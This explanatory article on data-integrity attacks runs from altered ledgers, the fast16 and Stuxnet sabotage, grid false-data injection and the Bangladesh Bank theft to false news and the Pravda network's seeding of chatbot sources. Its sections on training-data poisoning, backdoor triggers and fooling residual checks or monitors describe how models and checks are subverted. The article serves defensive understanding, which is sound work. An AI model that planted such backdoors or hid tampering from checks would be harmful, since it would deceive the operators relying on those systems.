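# Attacks on data integrity: poisoned training data, altered records and false information in business and security systems

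## What data integrity is and how it can be attacked

An attack on data integrity changes information that an organisation relies on, or plants false information where the organisation will collect it. The data may be business records, sensor readings, security logs, news, or the examples an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns from. Systems can keep running while staff and software make decisions from incorrect data. For example, a company may send money to a stranger's bank account or ship goods to a customer who will never pay for them.

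Security specialists treat integrity as one of three properties to protect, alongside confidentiality and availability. Title 44 of the U.S. Code defines confidentiality as keeping to the authorised limits on who may see information, availability as timely and reliable access to it, and integrity as guarding against "improper information modification or destruction". Under the statute, integrity also includes authenticity (a record comes from the person or system it appears to come from) and nonrepudiation (whoever made the record cannot plausibly deny it later).

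A wholesaler's record of a customer might contain a name, a delivery address and a credit limit of €5,000. An attacker who copies the record and sells it breaks confidentiality. One who encrypts the database and demands a ransom breaks availability, since the sales staff can no longer open the record. An attacker who raises the limit to €50,000 and changes the address to that of a rented garage breaks integrity, and the wholesaler ships the next large order there without further checks. Staff notice a locked database within minutes, but the altered record opens normally and looks like any other, so the wholesaler may learn of the change only when the bill goes unpaid.

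Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, observed that most discussion of computer security concerned disclosure, whereas businesses that control money and stock depend first on integrity. Bookkeepers had worked on the problem for centuries. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in two places, so changing only one entry unbalances the books. Almost forty years later, the security technologist Bruce Schneier still called integrity the neglected member of the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability, in a conference talk described in SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026).

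### How much the term covers

Definitions of data integrity differ mainly in how much they require of data before it is stored. An industrial-control standard quoted in the IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity* requires only that data has not been changed, destroyed or lost by accident or without authorization. A note to the standard expressly excludes "the trustworthiness of the source of the values".

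US and allied security agencies use a wider definition. The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued the guidance *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It defines data integrity as how far people can trust data because of its origin and history ("provenance, pedigree, lineage") and its conformity with the organisation's rules on how items of data must relate to one another. Data in transit must have "verifiably not been changed unexpectedly by a person or NPE" (a non-person entity, such as a program or a device). The agencies took this wording from the *Intelligence Community Data Management Lexicon* (2022), a glossary that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes for the US intelligence services.

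The choice of definition matters when, for example, a fraudster emails a company a forged invoice and the accounts system stores it unaltered. The record has integrity under the industrial standard but not under the agencies' definition, because the company has no good reason to trust its origin. The agencies' wider definition suits any organisation that acts on data from outside. Under it, data has integrity when nobody has changed it without authority and people can trust it because they know its origin and history.

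Schneier on Security's *The Age of Integrity* (2025) extends the term to cover correctness from collection to deletion, and treats a system that cannot guarantee accurate data as already in breach, even if nobody has manipulated anything. That definition makes sense for an engineer building a reliable system, but it has a drawback for an investigator because it groups typing mistakes with fraud, and the two call for different responses.

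### Altered data, false data and honest mistakes

Suppose the wholesaler doubts the €50,000 credit limit in a customer's record. A clerk may have correctly entered €5,000 in January, and someone may have changed the figure in March. Or the customer may have supplied forged accounts, and the clerk correctly entered the limit they justified. It is also possible that nobody intended to deceive the wholesaler. Perhaps the clerk typed an extra zero, or the figure was right two years ago, before the customer lost its largest contract.

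The field holds the same number in every case, so the wholesaler has to look elsewhere to find out what happened. Comparison with an earlier copy exposes data that someone altered after the clerk recorded it, but it does not expose the forged accounts, because that record has not changed since the clerk saved it. Only a comparison with the outside world, such as a call to the customer's bank, can show that the figure was false from the start. Clark and Wilson's model of integrity includes this kind of check. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) reproduces rules from the model, including a requirement to verify that trusted data represents the real world consistently. Stale data needs the same kind of check, because a value that nobody touches can become wrong as time passes. The ODNI lexicon defines accuracy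 as how correctly a value describes its real-life counterpart "as of a point in time".

Accidents can do as much damage as attacks. Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (2025) lists several, including a corrupted database file that forced the US Federal Aviation Administration to halt all departing flights in 2023. NASA lost the $328 million Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program calculated thrust in pound-seconds and another read the figures as newton-seconds.

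Telling accident from attack early still matters, because an attacker may have made other changes and hidden them. For AI systems, the NSA and its partners offer the rule of thumb that slow decline suggests data drift, in which incoming data gradually comes to differ from the data the system learned from, while an abrupt change suggests an attacker. The rule looks weak, because one of the agencies' own examples of drift, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, would be abrupt, and a patient attacker can spread small changes over months.

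Misinformation, meaning false statements that circulate whether or not anyone intends to deceive, belongs in the category of data that was false when recorded. Suppose a news site publishes an untrue report of a factory fire and a trading firm's software collects it. Nobody broke into the feed, and the firm holds exactly what the author wrote. Even a valid digital signature (a code that lets anyone check who approved a piece of data and that it has not changed since) would not show that the report is true. The agencies note in their advice on provenance that such information does not by itself show whether content is true. They class deliberately putting false statements into the data a model learns from as a form of data poisoning, a term that covers any deliberate addition, change or removal of such data to make the model behave as the attacker wants.

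### One invoice on its way to payment

Data usually reaches the people and programs that make decisions with it through a data pipeline, a series of steps that collect, store, transform and deliver it. Suppose a pump maker sends a factory an invoice for €18,400. The factory runs a fraud detector and an AI assistant alongside its accounts system, so the invoice goes beyond the accounts department.

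| Step | What happens to the invoice | Who can write to it, or to what it becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A clerk types it in, or software reads it from a PDF | The pump maker, anyone who can pass for the pump maker by email, the clerk |
| Storage | The accounts database keeps it beside the order and the supplier's bank details | Accounts staff, database administrators, anyone holding their passwords |
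| Transformation | Programs convert currencies, match the invoice to its order and copy it to other systems | Programmers, operators, the software's vendor |
| Model training | The invoice joins the examples from which the fraud detector learns | Data staff, contractors who mark the examples, everyone with access at an earlier step |
| Retrieval | The assistant fetches it, with contracts and policies, to answer a question | Anyone who can add a document to the folders it searches |
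| Payment decision | A manager or a program approves it and a payment file goes to the bank | The approver, anyone who can edit the file before it leaves |

The factory does not control the data that enters its system. Under the Clark and Wilson rules, this data remains untrusted until a program validates it, and the program must reject whatever it cannot validate. A program can easily check that the invoice number is new and that the sums add up, but it cannot verify from the invoice alone that the bank account belongs to the pump maker.

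The classic fraud at this step is to change data before or while it enters a computer, which takes no technical skill. An older name for this is data diddling. Molnar (1987), in *Putting Computer-Related Crime in Perspective*, attributed most computer crime to "data diddlers" in clerical, claims and customer-service jobs. In one case from that period, a railroad timekeeper filled in overtime forms with the names of colleagues who often worked late, but his own employee number. The office checked names and the payroll program read only numbers, so the fraud went undetected for years, until an auditor noticed the timekeeper's unusually high income.

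Clark and Wilson would allow changes to stored data only through approved programs, and would limit each user to particular programs and data. They would also divide a purchase among several people. Katzke and Ruthberg describe one person requesting the purchase, another issuing the order, another receiving the goods and another authorising payment, so that a thief needs accomplices. This protection weakens when all of them rely on the same supplier record. An intruder who can bypass the approved programs and write directly to the database can change the bank account in that record once and mislead everyone who consults it.

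Transformation gives an attacker reach. A false exchange rate in the conversion program misstates thousands of payments while every stored original stays correct.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes training as the stage in which a model learns its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, by reducing its error on a set of examples. In many systems each example has a label, the answer the model should learn to give, such as "genuine" or "fraudulent". A model that sorts inputs into fixed categories like these, such as the factory's fraud detector, is called a classifier. The detector derives its rules from past invoices, which is why, the agencies argue, an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate the system's logic.

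A language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then write its own answers. Developers often follow this training with fine-tuning, which uses a smaller set of examples to adapt the model to a particular task. The factory's assistant also uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first fetches documents related to a question and the language model then answers from them. A false contract in the assistant's folders affects only the answers that draw on it, and the system can no longer fetch it once an administrator has removed every copy. However, deleting a false example after the model has trained on it does not undo its effect on the model's parameters.

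The payment decision can also become training data. If the factory pays a forged invoice and nobody complains, the invoice may end up in next year's training data labelled "genuine", making the classifier slightly more likely to accept the next forgery. The agencies therefore want organisations to protect new data and user feedback to the same standard as the original training data.

### Who attacks, and what they want

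An attacker's options depend first on which parts of the pipeline they can write to. An outsider with no account at the factory can still publish a web page or a document and wait for the factory, or the company that trains its models, to collect it. This attacker often controls the content of a training example but not its label, which someone else chooses. NIST calls poisoning under this restriction "clean-label" and treats it separately.

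Some data comes from suppliers the organisation has invited to send it, such as the pump maker or a firm that sells mailing lists or ready-trained models. A model supplier can also change a model's parameters directly, without touching the data, which NIST calls model poisoning. Insiders such as the timekeeper already hold the rights they abuse, so the logs show an authorised person doing an ordinary task. An intruder who steals an employee's password gains the same rights, but usually lacks the employee's knowledge of which entries nobody checks.

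Attackers also differ in their aims. Some want to degrade the whole system, for example by making a fraud detector so error-prone that the factory stops using it. NIST classifies this as an attack on availability, even when the attacker does it by corrupting data, because users lose a service they could rely on. Others want to cause one specific error. A dishonest supplier may need the detector to pass only its own invoices, and it benefits if the detector stays accurate on all the others, because good overall results give the factory no reason to investigate. The same distinction applies outside machine learning, where an attacker might scramble a whole ledger or change one balance in it.

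A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only in response to a chosen signal, called the trigger. The factory's detector might work normally except that it passes any invoice with a certain phrase in the reference line. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the research literature that require control of both the training data and the data the finished model later receives, because the attacker must first plant the association and then present the trigger. An outsider who publishes web pages may find the later access hard to get. The pump maker already has both, since its old invoices become training examples and its new ones go to the finished model. A trigger also has to be rare in normal use, or the odd results would attract attention. This makes the backdoor hard to find by ordinary testing, since an accuracy test exposes it only if some of the test invoices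 contain the phrase.

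## Altering records and calculations in working systems

Malware from 2005 called fast16 corrupted engineering calculations without altering the engineers' files. It changed a simulation program in the computer's memory, so the program ran normally but returned wrong results. The security company SentinelOne gave the first public account of the malware in *fast16* (April 2026).

### fast16 and the repeated calculation

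fast16 consists of a carrier, which installs itself on a Windows computer and copies itself to others, and a driver, which runs inside the operating system. The driver sits between the disk and every program that reads from it. When Windows loads a program, the driver inspects the code on its way into memory. It ignores the code unless it bears the mark of Intel's compiler, a tool that turns a programmer's text into machine instructions.

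The driver then applies 101 rules, each of which describes a short sequence of machine instructions. When it finds one of these sequences, it either notes the address of a value it needs or diverts the program into the attackers' own code. Most of these changes help it take control of the program, as in other malware, but one injected block uses precise arithmetic to scale the numbers in three of the program's internal arrays. The vendor's file on the disk stays intact. Reinstalling the program would not help, because the driver would alter the fresh copy as well.

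Engineers who doubt a result can also repeat the calculation on another computer. The carrier copied the driver to neighbouring machines with weak administrator passwords, and SentinelOne pointed out that this made a second computer less likely to give a different result. Symantec's May 2026 report, *Fast16*, adds that the carrier kept to the local network and would not spread if it found any of 18 security products. A neighbouring machine that ran one of those products might therefore have stayed clean, in which case its results would have differed from the rest.

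SentinelOne looked for the target programs by turning the rules into search patterns and running them over a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns. The strongest candidates were LS-DYNA 970, which simulates crashes and explosions, PKPM, which analyses building structures, and MOHID, which models bodies of water. Symantec then confirmed that LS-DYNA and a similar program, AUTODYN, were targets. It also found that the rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of the software, which suggests that the attackers followed their targets' updates for years.

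Symantec found that the malware fast16 interfered only with simulations of high explosives. In the routines that Symantec linked to the simulation programs LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, it did so only once the simulated material reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Symantec concluded that the material was uranium being compressed by shock in a nuclear weapon. Anyone who tested an infected copy by simulating a car crash would have received correct results, just as a backdoor has no effect when its trigger is absent.

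The errors also began small. In the LS-DYNA routine, the stress values that represent pressure fall linearly from 100% of their true level at a density of 30 to 1% at 60. The program would report about 97% of the true value at 31 and about 90% at 33. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, an independent analysis published days after SentinelOne's, describes the same pattern in the injected code: values are unchanged up to a threshold, then fall along a line and level off. The code calculates the line once, when the attack starts, and applies it regardless of how the simulation develops.

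In Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the physicist David Albright told the journalist Kim Zetter that a reduction of 1 to 5% would probably not have looked unusual to an engineer. On the line that Symantec describes, the error reaches 5% at a density of about 31.5, so a simulation that went well beyond that density would have shown larger errors. Symantec thought an expert might have spotted inconsistencies, because fast16 changed single output values but not the others that depend on them.

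The attackers added a group of rules for an older build of the software after one for a newer build. Symantec suggests that the engineers had seen odd results and gone back to the earlier version, and that the attackers followed them. If so, the engineers blamed the vendor's software for the odd results.

Albright considers Iran the likely target of fast16 but cannot exclude North Korea or Syria. Zero Day reports that the malware may have targeted another program that Symantec could not identify, and that nobody knows whether the victims found it. The evidence that anyone used fast16 is indirect. In a leaked list, the NSA instructed its operators to ignore fast16 if they came across it, which implies that they might find it on real machines.

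The accounts also differ on what the engineers would have believed. According to Zero Day, the false pressures were meant to convince them that a sound design had failed. Symantec's own report leaves open whether they saw a false failure, a false success or just strange numbers.

Someone uploaded a sample to the malware-scanning site VirusTotal in 2017, and SentinelOne's Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade found it there in 2019. Zero Day reports that he could not work out its purpose until he and a colleague used AI to analyse it.

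### False meter readings in a power grid

fast16 could defeat a repeated calculation only by reaching the second computer. The operator of a power grid has a stronger check, because hundreds of meters measure overlapping parts of one physical system. If one meter gives a false reading, it should disagree with its neighbours. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker can choose false readings for which the disagreement never appears.

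A control centre cannot observe the whole condition of the grid directly. It estimates that condition from the meters, a process that engineers call state estimation, and operators use the result to decide, for example, whether a generator should produce more. In a simplified linear model of the grid, the readings follow the equation

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown quantities that describe the state of the grid, and e is the list of small measurement errors. H is a table of numbers used to calculate the reading each meter should show for any state. These numbers depend on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties.

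The grid has more meters than unknowns, so the control centre's software finds the state, x̂, that best fits all the readings. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, the difference between the actual readings and those x̂ would produce. If the size of the residual exceeds a threshold, the software reports bad data. Engineers set the threshold from the meters' normal error, so that ordinary noise rarely exceeds it.

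Now suppose an attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings. Liu and colleagues showed that the check cannot detect the change if a = Hc, where c is any error the attacker wants to introduce into the estimated state. The best fit moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly the old one. The false readings are the ones the meters would have shown if the state of the grid really had changed by c. Nothing in them conflicts.

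For example, suppose two equally accurate meters sit at opposite ends of a power line, losses are negligible, and both read 100 megawatts. The only unknown is the flow along the line. Each meter should show that flow, so H contains two ones, and the best fit is the average of the two readings.

| Readings | Best fit | Residuals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 100 | 0 and 0 | Passes |
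| 110 and 100 | 105 | 5 and −5 | Raises an alarm if meters normally agree closely |
| 110 and 110 | 110 | 0 and 0 | Passes, with the flow wrong by 10 |

Two meters measuring the same quantity rarely agree exactly. If they read 101 and 99, their residuals (differences from the average) are 1 and −1. An attacker who raises both readings by 10 leaves the residuals unchanged. Lowering the alarm threshold would not help detect this attack and would cause more false alarms on unaltered data.

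An attacker who controls only one of these two meters cannot change its reading without being detected. Liu and colleagues proved that, in a system with m meters and n unknowns, an undetectable change always exists once the attacker controls more than m − n meters, which means both meters in this example. In a large grid, far fewer can be enough because each meter depends on only a few of the unknowns. In a simulated grid with 300 buses (the points where lines meet) and 1,122 meters, an attacker needed only 10 meters in most cases to falsify one chosen quantity.

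The attack is still hard to carry out. The attacker has to know H, which normally only the control centre has and which changes whenever engineers take equipment out of service. They must also tamper with meters in protected substations or alter the readings in transit. Liu and colleagues acknowledged both obstacles. They added that experienced operators might notice something odd, and that the linear model becomes inaccurate for large grids.

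Xiao and Weng (2026) removed two of these limits in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*. They used the full, nonlinear equations of power flow and assumed an attacker who does not know the details of the grid. They argue geometrically that only some combinations of readings are physically possible, and that the residual measures how far a given combination is from the nearest possible one. With the two meters, the possible combinations are those in which both readings are equal. An attacker can therefore avoid increasing the residual by raising both readings by the same amount instead of raising only one.

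In Xiao and Weng's model, the attacker learns the shape of the set from past readings and the general laws of power flow. Utilities increasingly send such data to outside analytics companies, which gives an attacker more places to steal it. Xiao and Weng tested the idea only on simulated grids, with 14 to 200 buses, and concluded that operators need defences beyond checking measurements against each other. The attacker must also be able to change the readings.

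Defenders can exploit that last requirement. If engineers secure one of the two meters on the line, any change to the other creates a residual. Liu and colleagues cite follow-up work by Bobba and colleagues, who calculated a minimum number of meters a utility must protect to stop the attack. They also cite Kosut and colleagues, who proposed using prior knowledge of which states are likely. For example, a flow of 110 may fit every meter but still be implausible on a night when the line usually carries 60.

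### Changing both sides of a ledger

Double-entry bookkeeping has the same weakness as the two meters. When the factory receives the pump maker's invoice for €18,400, the accounts system records the amount both as a purchase and as money owed to the supplier. At the end of the month, the software checks that the two sides of the ledger have equal totals.

An attacker who raises only the purchase entry to €28,400 leaves the books €10,000 out of balance. If they raise both entries by €10,000, the totals agree. The true amount is x in this case, and the two entries are the two meters. Someone with write access to the database can usually change two rows as easily as one. The monthly reports will agree too, since the software calculates them from the altered entries.

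Comparing the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note gives more protection, but only if the attacker cannot edit those as well. The pump maker's own books still show €18,400, so the factory would discover the difference by asking for a statement of account. No check within the ledger can replace this comparison with an outside record, which is the kind of check that Clark and Wilson's rules require.

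An attacker can also add new entries that agree with the existing ones, which is easier if they can read the records. El Cronista (2026) describes a breach of a database that Atticus Administration ran to reimburse retired New York City workers for medical charges from a fund of up to $53 million. An unknown user entered the system several times and could see names, internal identification numbers, medical providers and the amounts due to each person. On October 12 the system received reimbursement requests marked "invalid". The health plan EmblemHealth suspects that the attackers wanted to divert retirees' payments into accounts under their own control.

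Someone who has seen a retiree's identification number and the exact sum due can write a claim that matches both. The "invalid" mark suggests that another check caught these requests. El Cronista reports no change to an existing record, so the known integrity problem is false new claims.

### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016 thieves sent forged payment instructions to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in the name of Bangladesh's central bank, Bangladesh Bank, which kept part of its foreign reserves there. The instructions went through SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to order payments from one another. The thieves tried to take $951 million, according to BAE Systems' *Two bytes to $951m* (2016), and stole $101 million, according to Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist*.

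A fraudulent SWIFT transfer leaves several traces at the bank that appears to have ordered it. The bank's SWIFT software keeps a record of the message, a confirmation comes back when the money leaves the account, and later statements show a lower balance. The software also prints confirmations for staff to read. BAE Systems analysed malware that could suppress all of these traces.

The malware first changed two bytes of the SWIFT software in memory so that the software treated a failed validity check as a success. This let the malware alter the local database. It searched the bank's messages for identifiers that BAE Systems expected to belong to the thieves' transfers, and deleted the matching records. It could also change the amounts in balance messages to hide the missing money. It intercepted confirmations on their way to the printer and printed altered copies instead. Every hour, it reported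 whether someone had logged in to or out of the SWIFT software. Its main routine was set to stop at 6 am on February 6, after the two days in which the transfers probably took place.

Altering the printouts mattered because paper was a second record, and staff who saw an unfamiliar transfer on it could have tried to stop the payment. But the printouts came from the same computer as the database, so once the malware controlled that computer, it could make the screen and the printout match even though neither was consistent with the account in New York.

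BAE Systems found the malware in an online repository, to which a user in Bangladesh had submitted it, rather than getting it from the bank, and said only that it believed the files were linked to the theft. Paganini, on the site Security Affairs, noted that Bangladeshi police had not found the malware, though their forensic work was still under way. The code contained Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT identifier, and the program files had build dates of February 4 and 5, 2016. *These Cyber Thieves Hacked the Heart of the Global Financial System* (2016), a Reuters story in Fortune, reports that SWIFT confirmed it knew of malware aimed at its client software. This evidence makes the link very likely. It remains unclear how much of the concealment worked on the day, and BAE Systems could not say how the thieves sent the transfers or installed the malware.

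Bangladesh later recovered $20 million from Sri Lanka, about $14 million by other means, and $68,000 through the Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in the Philippines. That left about $67 million missing when Prothom Alo published these figures. By then, a court in Dhaka had ordered the confiscation of $81 million held at RCBC, but the police had not yet given the court their investigation report. Its submission was postponed for the hundredth time, the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com reported on November 25, 2026.

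The malware could not change the Federal Reserve's records, so the deception could last only until somebody compared them with the bank's own. The thieves needed only to delay detection, which, as BAE Systems observed, gave them more time to launder the money.

### Stuxnet's replayed readings

Stuxnet, malware that Zero Day attributes to the United States and Israel, attacked the uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. It had to hide a physical process from the people and alarms continuously monitoring it. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) reconstructed how it did so from the code and what he could learn about the plant.

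The earlier version of Stuxnet closed valves so that gas built up inside the centrifuges and put stress on their rotors. To hide the rising pressure, the malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings before closing the valves, then played them in a loop to the control-room screens and alarm software during the attack. The plant's legitimate control program also kept running on the false values, but its commands no longer affected the valves.

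The plant also had separate pressure controllers, which could open exhaust valves if the pressure rose too far. These had a data link to the main controller, which Stuxnet had taken over. Langner thinks, though he is not certain, that the malware used this link to recalibrate the pressure sensors, so that the separate controllers treated any pressure as normal and left the exhaust valves shut.

Stuxnet's rotor-speed attack came in a later and simpler version, which suspended the control program for up to an hour. The program therefore stopped updating the speeds stored in the controller's memory, and any screen that displayed them would have shown the last values from before the attack. Those values looked correct because rotor speed is constant in normal operation. Popular accounts often say that Stuxnet played back recorded readings during this attack, but Langner says this is a mistake.

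Both methods had weaknesses. Readings from real sensors fluctuate, so a program that searched for exact repeats would have flagged an archive with the same 21 seconds over and over. A more careful attacker could add artificial noise to avoid this. The rotor-speed attack slowed the centrifuges from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 120 and then brought them back up. Langner remarks that staff in the hall could have heard this if they had taken off their ear protection.

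How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. Outsiders don't know how many controllers it infected, and Langner accepts that the problems inspectors recorded at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause. His analysis is much stronger on what the code would do than on what happened in the plant.

### Who can change the check

The victims in these cases had checks. The engineers could use another computer, Bangladesh Bank had paper confirmations, and Natanz had alarms and separate pressure controllers. The checks were weak because an attacker who could change the original data could also change what the checks relied on. A check can expose tampering only if it relies on something the attacker cannot reach.

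The factory therefore needs to ask who can write to each record. Suppose it compares its ledger every night with a copy on a backup server. If one administrator's password opens both machines, an intruder who steals it can change both the ledger and the copy, and the comparison will find no difference. A statement that an accountant downloads directly from the bank is better evidence, provided the intruder does not also control the accountant's computer. Tamper-evident logs, which are designed to expose later changes, likewise work only if someone keeps a reference that the intruder cannot replace.

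A separate record also helps only if someone checks it in time. The Federal Reserve's books could reveal the forged transfers, but checking them after the money had been laundered could do little to recover it. The factory therefore gains most by confirming a changed bank account or an unusually large amount before it pays, using a telephone number it held before the change arrived. These checks take staff time, and records that nobody has altered often disagree for a few days while payments are on their way. A company that investigated every small difference would soon stop taking the alarms seriously, so it makes sense to keep the slowest checks for decisions that it cannot easily reverse.

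## False public information that companies and their software act on

A company can receive a false public statement through a news feed, search engine or chatbot, and a person or program may act on it before anyone checks it. A correction usually follows, but it cannot reverse every sale, order or payment made in the meantime. This can happen even when nobody meant to deceive.

### The hijacked Associated Press account

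At 1:07 p.m. Eastern time on April 23, 2013, the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a major news agency, falsely reported two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Barack Obama. Intruders had taken over the account after phishing attempts (messages meant to trick staff into revealing passwords) on the agency's network, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013).

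The Dow Jones index of large US companies fell about 1%, from 14,697 to 14,554. Oil prices and the yield on US government bonds also dropped briefly, the Associated Press (2013) reported. The S&P 500, a broader index of US shares, lost $136.5 billion in value, according to a Reuters estimate cited by KQED. AP issued a denial at 1:12, and Twitter suspended AP's account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). The market recovered within minutes.

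Some trading firms already ran programs that scanned headlines and social media posts and placed orders without waiting for a person. The speed of the fall suggests that such programs did some of the selling, though prices alone cannot show how much. AP's news wire, the feed newsrooms rely on, was a better source, and the message never appeared there, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*. Its absence was a reason to doubt the message but did not prove it false in the first minute, because an agency might post urgent news on Twitter first.

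The market regained the $136.5 billion, but some of the gains went to different investors from those who had taken the losses. Suppose a fund held $10 million of shares that moved with the Dow, and its program sold them at the lowest point. The fund would have lost about $97,000, because buying the same shares back after the recovery would have cost that much more than it received for them. Whoever bought the shares from the fund would have gained that amount.

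### A false headline without an intruder

On April 7, 2025, investors were hoping for relief from the import tariffs President Donald Trump had announced five days earlier. In *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause*, Czopek (2025) traced how a false report of that relief spread.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:30 a.m. | Fox News asks the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett about a 90-day pause in tariffs. He replies that the president will decide. |
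| 10:09 | Share prices start to climb. |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with about 700 followers, posts that Hassett said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an account with 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, posts the same claim. |
| About 10:14 | The website ForexLive warns that the source is unclear. The business channel CNBC repeats the claim on air, and Reuters then publishes it, citing CNBC. |
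| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House calls the claim "fake news". |

The S&P 500 rose by more than 7% and then lost nearly all of the gain, according to Fortune (2025). NPR (2025) reported that the stock market swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, and attributed the swing to the posts on X. That explanation is less certain because, by Czopek's timeline, prices were already rising two minutes before the first post. Hammer Capital later said that trading desks were sending out the headline at 10:09, so the claim may have circulated privately first. Czopek could not establish who wrote the headline.

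Each repetition made the claim look better supported. The people behind Walter Bloomberg, a popular market account, told *The Wall Street Journal* that they found the headline credible because the market was moving. CNBC used the headline to explain the same movement, and Reuters relied on CNBC. A program that counted sources would have found three that agreed, although all of them were repeating one claim. Like Bangladesh Bank's printouts, which came from the same computer as the altered database, these reports were not independent evidence.

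AP could deny its own message within five minutes. Correcting the tariff claim took 24 minutes from the first rise in prices because journalists needed an answer from the White House. A trader who waits that long may miss the whole price movement, but a factory deciding whether to buy imported steel early loses almost nothing by waiting, so it has little reason to let a headline trigger an order automatically.

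On April 9, Trump announced a 90-day pause on some tariffs for every country except China. Hassett had still not said what the headline attributed to him, but a company that recorded "no tariff pause" as a fact on April 7 would have needed to update that record two days later.

### False claims of a data breach

False reports can also concern the company itself. In October 2025 news sites reported that a breach of Gmail had exposed 183 million passwords. Google said the reports were false and came from a misunderstanding of databases of stolen logins. The figure came from Have I Been Pwned, a website that tells people whether their login details have leaked, which had just added 183 million email addresses from a collection gathered by malware, largely from people's own computers. Most of the addresses had already appeared in earlier leaks, and some of the passwords were genuine. A Gmail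 user who found their address in the collection could wrongly conclude that it had leaked from Google.

A company accused of a breach has to investigate even if nothing happened. Suppose an anonymous seller claims to be selling the pump maker's customer database and publishes 500 records as a sample. If the customer numbers are in a format the pump maker has never used, the sample is probably invented. If the customers are real, the seller may have taken their details from an older leak, a delivery company or the customers' own computers. The pump maker can search its logs for a large data export, but finding none is reassuring only if the logs go back far enough and an intruder could not have edited them.

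The investigation takes days, but customers want an answer at once. EU law gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator after becoming aware of a personal data breach, so lawyers have to judge early whether the claim is credible. Customers' software may act even sooner. If the factory uses a service that scores suppliers on security news, a false report could cause the factory's software to block the pump maker's connection and delay its orders.

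A quick denial is not enough, because some denials turn out to be incomplete. In March 2025 Oracle denied a breach of its cloud service after a hacker offered stolen login data for sale. In April it told customers that a hacker had taken user names from two obsolete servers, which it did not count as part of that service. The pump maker would be more convincing if it explained what it had checked, how far back its logs went and where the sample probably came from.

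### The Pravda network

Many people now get news from chatbots that search the web and summarise what they find. Anyone who can get a false page into the search results may influence the answer without tampering with the chatbot.

In February 2024 the French government agency Viginum, which monitors foreign disinformation, exposed a group of websites now known as the Pravda network. The sites publish almost no original material. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reports in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that they republish Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. It also reports that Viginum traced the network to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*,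 counted 6.3 million articles from the network in 2025.

Hardly anyone reads these articles on the sites themselves. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, suspects that the articles are aimed at software, and calls the tactic "LLM (large language model) grooming". Its researchers described this as the network's potential intent in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

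There is direct evidence that some other Russian operators aim to influence AI systems. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told Russian officials in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". According to a Bloomberg report summarised in Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, leaked plans of the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under Western sanctions, describe reference websites built for collection into AI datasets. Neither source shows that TigerWeb has the same aim.

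### What the audits measured

Pravda pages can influence a chatbot's answer if they are in the model's training data or if the chatbot finds them when it searches the web. Most audits cannot distinguish between these two causes because they record only the final answer and the links beneath it.

NewsGuard's March 2025 audit found that chatbots repeated the network's claims a third of the time, which is the most widely quoted figure. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, found a much lower rate. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) looked for links to any source attributed to the Russian state.

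| Audit | Sample | Repeated or supported a false claim | Cited Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 answers from 10 chatbots about 15 false claims | 33.6% | 56 answers (12%) |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 answers from 4 chatbots to 13 questions | 21 answers (5%) | 34 answers (8%) |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 300 answers from 4 chatbots in 5 languages | Not measured | 2 links |
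| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | 30 answers from Claude about 10 pro-Kremlin claims | 5 answers (17%) | 3 Pravda sites |

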